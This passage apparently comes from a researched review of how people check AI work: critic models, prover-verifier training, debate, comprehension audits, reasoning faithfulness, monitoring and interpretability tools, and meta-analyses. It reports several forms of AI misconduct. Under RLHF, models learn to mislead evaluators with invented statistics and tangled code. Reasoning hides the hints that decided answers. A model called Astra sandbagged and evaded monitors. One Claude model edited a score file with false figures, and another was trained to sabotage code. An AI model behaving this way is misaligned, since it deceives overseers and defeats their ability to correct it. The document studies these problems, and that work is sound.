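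The researchers could also adjust how thorough the critic was. For each program, software generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

*r* + λ · *h*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a setting. Suppose one critique has three comments and a score of 2.0, and another has six comments and a score of 1.4. With λ at 0.1, the shorter one wins by 2.3 to 2.0. With λ at 0.3, the longer one wins by 3.2 to 2.9. A higher λ catches more bugs but also produces more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

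### What the critic found and what it made up

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors who reviewed the code did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the specialised code libraries.

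Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete or add comments, were more thorough than contractors working alone. The assisted contractors were no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself, but they removed some of the invented and trivial faults it reported. Contractors working alone still raised the fewest false alarms. The main results concern thoroughness, not speed, so it isn't clear whether editing a critique is quicker than writing one.

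The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Among answers where the critic reported a problem, second contractors who saw the critique found a substantial fault in 24%. Second contractors without critiques found one in only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group. Some of the gain could come from choosing which answers to recheck, which is useful in itself when there isn't time to recheck them all.

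For an ordinary reviewer, the main gap in this evidence is how often a critique would persuade someone to reject a correct program. The experiment couldn't measure this because both sets of test programs contained known bugs. Suppose a critic reports a serious fault in 80% of wrong programs and 20% of correct ones. If 5% of 1,000 programs are wrong, it will flag 40 wrong programs and 190 correct ones. At five minutes each, dismissing the false alarms would take almost 16 hours. Newer critics probably invent fewer faults, which would reduce this time.

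### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to train the first model to produce outputs that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with primary school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes step-by-step solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who knows less than the AI.

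The prover earns rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly. These solutions must be correct when the prover is in its "helpful" role and wrong when it is in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so that it learns to spot subtler errors. Ideally, the verifier would accept every helpful solution (completeness) and reject every wrong one (soundness).

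The most successful version of the reward compares each solution's score with the average for its batch. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above it earns the difference if its correctness suits the role, and loses the difference if not. Suppose that the prover, in its helpful role, generates four solutions with an average score of 0.75:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward |
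|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Correct, hard to follow | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1 |

The third solution is correct but does worse than the second, so the prover learns to be clear as well as correct.

Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the model only to get the right answer raised its accuracy but made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. When the model received prover-verifier training instead, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those of the untrained starting model, and many more of them were correct.

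The prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how much better reviewers become at finding errors. Suppose one model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, so 25 wrong outputs per 1,000 get through. If a clearer model were wrong 10% of the time, reviewers would have to catch 75% of its errors to let through the same number, and someone would have to redo 75 rejected outputs instead of 25. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that separating the model's working from a proof written for the reader might avoid the loss of accuracy.

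The method needs problems with known answers, such as primary school maths problems, and many legal or medical questions lack them. Training worked with verifiers about a thousandth the size of the prover, measured by the computing power used to train them, but became unstable with much smaller ones. When the verifier was as large as the prover, people found the solutions hard to follow. The contractors got worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, but that result comes from a pilot that the researchers say had design flaws.

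### When training for approval hides mistakes

Companies often train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people can't tell when an answer is wrong, the method can reward answers that merely look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch.

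In one task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could see the text, the model's choice and its argument. In the other, 10 university students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

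The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on general preferences between chatbot answers and once on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of text. For the programs, they used an automatic stand-in for human approval: a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot usually tried two or three simple test cases.

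| Task and training | Error detection rate, before | Error detection rate, after | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 53% | 30% | 41% | 48% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 59% | 35% | 43% | 59% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% | 31% | 46% |

The training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. In the second row, people were wrong 59% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. They put in at least as much effort as before. The freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more test cases.

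Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and sometimes contained invented statistics or selective quotations. The programs became more tangled, so the students relied on testing instead of reading, and wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote. One program passed all of the student's tests but only 27% of the official ones, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests.

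These were small models from 2023, and few people took part, especially in the programming task. Still, most participants got worse in every version of the experiment. When the researchers trained the models on whether outputs were actually correct, the remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from what the training rewards. That would also explain the better result from Kirchner and colleagues, who rewarded their prover for being correct as well as convincing. When they rewarded only convincingness in a separate test, some provers learned to produce mostly wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

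Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, extend this concern to AI systems that do research. They argue that if training removes the mistakes people notice, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" when the test works only if the model being tested doesn't recognise it as a test. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but it implies that a fall in the number of errors reviewers catch could mean either that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that its mistakes have become harder to see.

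Critics could develop the same problem. Because people's ratings determine which critiques earn rewards, a critic could learn to describe faults that merely sound plausible. Planted bugs reduce this risk, since the rater knows about at least one real fault, but they don't help the rater judge claims about other parts of the code.

### Debate between two models

If one persuasive model can mislead a judge, a second model might expose it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a person who knows less about the subject decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the method works if it is easier to argue convincingly for the truth than for a falsehood. Si and colleagues tested two-sided explanations in fact-checking, but they used a single set, so the models could not reply to each other.

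Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), mainly with questions about stories the judges had not read. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that software had verified. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

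Consultancy of this kind is a weak baseline, because a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right only 50% of the time. Real AI systems choose which answer to argue for and are often right, so a tougher baseline is someone who accepts every answer the system gives.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this tougher comparison in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people on Prolific and asked each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. Its direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions. Before the discussion, half the participants also read a machine-generated argument for each of the two answers, in effect a one-round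 debate.

People were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, while the model was right 75% of the time. After the discussion, people who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. When the model's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others. This result is more encouraging for reviewers, but it comes from an exploratory analysis.

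Participants got the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, an error detection rate of about 38%. They also rejected roughly 18% of its right answers. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, combined useful information from several of its replies, or did both. Trying to draw out contradictions would be much less useful with a model whose replies consistently supported its wrong answers.

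### Twenty minutes of research per answer

The participants in that study spent about seven minutes on each question and could consult only the model. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, gave each 48 questions over several weeks, and let them search the web for about 20 minutes per question. Everyone saw detailed answers from GPT-4, which were again right 75% of the time. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them check its answer.

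One question was how to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban. GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku* over the one with *krixa*, which it translated as "scream". Participants were advised in the research list to look up both words first, then check the grammar. This advice seems sensible, though experts judged only about 40% of all the generated research questions likely to help a non-expert.

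People with the lists were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the first group of recruits, people with the lists did slightly worse. That difference disappeared in the second group, where participants earned a $15 bonus for right answers and had more time for research. Neither the people with the lists nor those without them did better than someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4, even though 48 questions at 20 minutes each come to 16 hours of research per person.

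People also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks three statements and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, even if the mistake is in a fourth.

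Ten other people answered the same questions without AI help and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers kept good researchers from scoring higher, but a company could easily test this by having some of its reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's.

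### More code than people can read

Software companies have a problem with the quantity of AI-written code as well as with the difficulty of checking single outputs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI produces at least 75% of their new code. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

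They also analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Programmers on these projects submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on before the changes take effect. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. By the end of that period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, and the true share is probably higher.

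Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted every contributor equally. Among accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests per quarter, the rate was below 30%.

Reviewers also commented less per line of code. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with AI and to 46% for the others. If the number of comments had stayed the same while the amount of code rose by 183%, the rate would have fallen to 35%. The decline is therefore roughly what Naito's model of overload would predict if reviewers had a fixed amount of time, although the figures for output and comments cover different sets of pull requests. Fewer comments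 could also mean that the code had fewer faults. The analysis doesn't measure how long people spent on reviews or how many bugs they missed.

Critics might help reviewers keep up, but people could then approve code that nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new code library understood it less well, were worse at debugging, and did not work significantly faster. People who lose these skills may also find it harder to tell the real faults a critic reports from the invented ones.

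### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for AI-generated work understand it. Independent auditors choose a piece of work at an AI company, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

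Someone on the team must be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the code and the decisions behind it, and the team must be reasonably familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since even experts often can't. The auditors assess what the team understood when it approved the work, so studying just before the meeting shouldn't count.

The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company must pause releases that depend on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would stop the whole unit from releasing anything and could force the company to withdraw earlier releases. The auditors would not blame individuals, and the company could not punish individuals for a bad result.

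Because the auditors examine only a sample, the work can grow much faster than the number of audits. If a share *r* of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if 5% of the work would fail, and 459 if 1% would. Random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but to find a rare gap the auditors would need clues about where to look, such as a large change that nobody commented on.

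The audits might also make people check more carefully before they approve something, because they could later have to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But a team could explain a program's design perfectly and still have missed a line that leaks a password. Planted errors would directly measure whether reviewers find bugs, so a company would probably need both audits and planted errors.

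No company has yet tried a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. Such an audit would require outside evaluators to have access similar to what employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this access, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Auditors with enough expertise are also scarce, and some would depend on the companies they audit for income or access.

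## Whether a model's account of its decision reports the real cause

A comprehension audit tests what people understand about an AI's work. An auditor who wants to know why the AI reached a decision will probably start with the rationale the AI gave, but that rationale can be well written and persuasive without naming the real cause.

If an analyst asks a language model why it flagged a transfer as fraud, the model generates a likely answer from the transfer, its verdict and the question. It has learned from its training text what good explanations look like, so it could probably write a sensible one for the opposite verdict too.

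Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model processes it first, but it can also leave out part of the cause. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that this happens even with ordinary questions not designed to mislead. The models had consistent biases that never appeared in their written reasoning, which gave other grounds for the resulting answers. This was less common in models trained to reason at length, but it still occurred.

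### A professor's wrong answer

It is very hard to identify the true cause of a large model's answer, so researchers plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

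The disclosure rate is the share of the remaining cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In an invented example, a model is asked which of Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter. The question is then repeated with a note that a Stanford astronomy professor believes the answer is Saturn, and the model answers Saturn. It reasons that gas giants spin quickly and that Saturn, the least dense, spins fastest. Only the note has changed, so it is the likely cause, but the model's reasoning doesn't mention the professor. If the same kind of note changes the model's answer on 30 of 100 questions, and the model acknowledges the note in its reasoning on 12 of those 30, the disclosure rate is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count because the note had no visible effect on the answers.

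According to Young, Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They took a set of difficult reasoning tasks and added features such as an expert's suggested answer. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a reviewer shouldn't treat length as a sign of completeness. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this less than 2% of the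 time.

### Disclosure in twelve newer models

Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text changed 10,276 answers. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not clearly disclose hints more often than smaller ones.

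These results don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure.

The measured disclosure rate depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found disclosure in 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a keyword match raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone and asked whether the answer depended on the hint, found disclosure in 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods.

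| Hint | Disclosure found by keywords and panel | Disclosure found by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

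The professor hint produced the largest gap because a model can mention a professor in its reasoning without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. "The professor says Saturn, but I'll work it out myself" would pass the keyword search even if the model then argued for Saturn. A mention may be enough for a reviewer, since it shows that something other than the evidence could have influenced the answer, but an investigator who wants to know what decided the case needs the stricter standard.

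The 35.5% disclosure rate for the earlier-answer hint may be low partly because some of the answers would have changed without the hint. In the sixth condition, Young only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, without adding any text, and 186 answers (about 3%) changed to that option. With the earlier-answer hint, 650 answers changed in the same number of attempts. If 186 of those would have changed anyway, there was no influence from the hint to disclose in those cases, and the disclosure rate among the rest would be about 50%.

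Reviewers often see only the final answer and a short explanation. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of the model that generated rationales for CSIRO's document-checking experiment, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. It may also exist simply because the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, the reviewer would not learn about the hint.

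Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tests depend on hints misleading the model, which happens less often with newer models. The paper quotes Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no workable test designed specifically for the faithfulness of reasoning.

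### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Companies also use a model's written reasoning to detect misconduct by the model. For this purpose, the reasoning doesn't have to report every cause, as long as a person or program reading it can tell when the model is doing something it shouldn't. Researchers call this property monitorability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over the content of its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The overview gives no detection rates, but the longer model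 card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from monitors reading the reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor, not because it behaves better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

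### Predicting the next answer

Another test of faithfulness, which doesn't require a planted cause, is whether an explanation correctly predicts the model's answers to related questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. Someone who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If the model answers that they don't, the explanation misrepresents how it decides.

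An earlier paper, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), set out two requirements for a good explanation on this test. The explanation should show how the model handles other questions as well as the original one, and predictions based on it should match what the model does.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The researchers changed each of 50 original questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a word or adding a fact.

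With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of five. Hong and Roth present this as evidence that explanations help people. But with 700 predictions in each condition, the gain was about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance, and accuracy did not improve for two of the seven kinds of change. The explanations affected people's confidence much more clearly than their accuracy.

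The volunteers did better when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question. Some volunteers picked up an irrelevant detail instead. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded from this that the model would call police work dangerous.

Mayne and colleagues found larger gains when language models made the predictions. They tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two details. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the second answer, with and without the explanation for the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

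gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The explained models scored between 11% and 37%. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's volunteers gained about 5%, although they worked on different questions.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These substitutes were almost as useful, with average gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The difference was small but consistent, so a model's own explanation seems to contain some information that the substitutes lack. But most of its predictive value comes from reasons that another model could produce from the case and the answer.

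Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted the second answer incorrectly after reading them. In one case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

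### Decoding internal activity

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word the model processes. Several research groups are trying to translate activations into language so that investigators don't have to rely on what the model writes about itself.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. Their software records an activation *v* from the model under investigation and adds it to the oracle's own activation *h* at a placeholder in the question:

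new *h* = *h* + |*h*| · *v* / |*v*|

The vertical bars mean the length of the list, treated as an arrow in space. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, the software shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it, so that a large activation doesn't overwhelm the question. An investigator can then ask, for example, what secret the model is keeping.

The oracles learned from about a million questions with known answers. Some were about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. For the rest, the oracle had to supply the words just before or after the recorded activations.

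The researchers tested the oracles on models whose secrets they already knew. One set of models hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On another task, involving secret instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracles make many wrong guesses, and they often answer with little basis because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in two of the three kinds of training data and proposes better conversations to train on, activations from several layers at once and a stronger signal at the placeholder.

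Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), published in July, describes a method that produces single words rather than sentences. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word at some later point. It needs no second model. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the calculation for each layer:

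*J* = average of [change in final activation / small change in this layer's activation]

word scores = *W* · *J* · *h*

The average covers the current position and all later ones in each of 1,000 sample texts. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. The activation under investigation is *h*, and *W* is the table the model already uses to turn its final activation into word scores. The software also rescales the numbers before applying *W*. The result is the list of highest-scoring words.

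A word on this list could merely accompany the real cause, so Anthropic tested the lens by changing the patterns. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Changing the supposed cause changed the answer in the expected way, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible rationale.

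However, the patterns the lens detects make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the lens had missed whatever kept it writing in Spanish. The basic version also can't show a concept that takes more than one vocabulary item to write, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

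Anthropic has used the lens in safety audits. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance, and it edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false figures, the lens showed "manipulation". In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "fraud" and "secretly" even on ordinary requests where the output looked unremarkable. Such words still need interpretation. The lens showed "fake" for the sabotage model, but also for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processed a staged blackmail scenario. Anthropic took the word in the blackmail scenario to mean that the model had recognised the test.

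These examples do not measure whether the lens helps investigators find problems faster or more often. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their oracles on set tasks and with an automated auditor, not with human investigators. Their oracle did about as well as an existing method at helping the auditor work out what a model's extra training had been about. People might do better or worse than the auditor, because they would also have to decide which of the oracle's fluent answers to believe. A tool that names the right secret word one time in five could save or waste a lot of work, depending on whether each wrong guess takes seconds or a day to rule out.

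### When the cause matters

If a reviewer can check an answer directly, a faithful explanation adds little, which is also Fok and Weld's view. All the hints in Young's experiment pointed to wrong answers, so someone with an astronomy table would reject "Saturn" whether or not the model mentioned the professor. Faithfulness also adds little in most document checking and for any program that a reviewer can test thoroughly.

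Checking whether a decision is correct doesn't help much when the problem is the reason for it. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan because of their nationality, and that person would in fact have failed to repay. The reviewer would find nothing wrong with the outcome, but the bank may have broken the law, and the model will probably treat other applicants the same way. A list of influential factors could reveal this if nationality is a separate column in the data, but a language model that reads the whole application has no such columns.

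A rationale that discloses a forbidden ground is strong evidence that the model used it, but a rationale that doesn't mention one is only weak evidence that the model didn't. Suppose nationality decided 100 of 1,000 refusals, and the model discloses this in 70% of those cases and never mentions nationality otherwise. A reviewer who reads every rationale will find 70 of the 100. Nationality also decided 30 of the other 930 refusals, or about 3%. If the model discloses it only 29% of the time, roughly the rate in the final answers Young examined, nationality decided 71 of the remaining 971, or about 7%. The same applies to the J-lens, which can miss a cause that lies outside the patterns it reads.

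The bank can test the model more directly by changing the applicant's nationality, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes. Mayne and colleagues exposed the misleading explanation about the car this way, and the test works even if every rationale is false. But someone has to suspect nationality first. The model might also infer nationality from a name or a school, so changing the stated nationality might not be enough. Rationales and decoded activity are useful for finding factors that nobody had thought to test.

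Predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is harder, because nobody can run every future case in advance. Explanations help on average, but the gain varies by subject. Mayne and colleagues measured a gain of 43% for diabetes predictions and only 6% for moral dilemmas. A bank that wanted to rely on explanations to predict its model's behaviour would have to measure the gain on its own cases, and measure it again when it changed the model.

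An analyst with 40 seconds per transfer can't do any of this, but the bank could run the tests once for each new version of the model and give its analysts a short list of the factors that wrongly changed the verdict.

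## Results pooled across experiments, and ways to make reviewers check

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into a more precise estimate. Researchers convert each result to a common scale, usually Hedges' *g* (the measure from the Magentic-UI study), and then take a weighted average:

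pooled effect = Σ *w* · *g* / Σ *w*

*w* = 1 / (*v* + τ²)

Here *v* is the variance of one experiment's estimate, which is smaller for larger experiments, and τ² estimates how much the true effect differs between experiments. Suppose three experiments find effects of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, with variances of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01, and τ² is 0.02. Their weights are 10, 25 and 33, and the pooled effect is 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.28. A simple average would be higher, at 0.13, because it gives the smallest experiment, which found the largest effect, as much weight as the others.

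### Better than a person alone, or better than a bare prediction

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments from nine articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Both compared people who saw an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who saw only the prediction, and with people who worked alone.

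| Analysis | Comparison group | Effects pooled | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | People alone | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | People alone | 38 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | People with the prediction | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | People with the prediction | 68 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first two rows mostly show that predictions help, though someone who says that explanations help may be referring to them. The last two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, which is very small. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is about five points and an effect of 0.09 is about one.

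Even that one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or possible selective reporting. Explanations had an effect of 0.05 in the studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Without those four, the pooled effect is 0.07 and its interval includes zero. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version with 14 articles, also estimated the effect at 0.09. Nearly doubling the number of articles narrowed the interval but did not increase the estimate.

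A small average effect can hide large effects in particular experiments. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so a company that adds explanations could see a considerable gain or loss. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals, so the company can't predict which it will see from the type of explanation. Haag suspects that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task, but did not test this. Neither analysis sorted the explanations by whether people could use them to check the AI's answer, which might have explained more of the variation.

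*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, Nature Human Behaviour, 2024) set a tougher standard by comparing people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It covered 370 effects from 74 studies. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. It tended to do better where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI was. Explanations made no difference on average.

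### Which experiments the averages cover

Schemmer and Haag included only experiments in which people chose between fixed options and the researchers measured accuracy. The tasks in the nine articles included judging whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a hotel review was fake and what breed a dog was. One of the nine covers Bansal's experiment with reviews and LSAT questions. Both analyses left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because practice could distort the comparison. That rule would exclude both studies of the retailer's fraud analysts.

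The two analyses also differed in how they classified confidence scores. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as explanations, while Haag counted them as part of the bare prediction. Confidence scores sometimes help as much as reasons do, as in Bansal's experiment, so this choice could shift the results a little in either direction.

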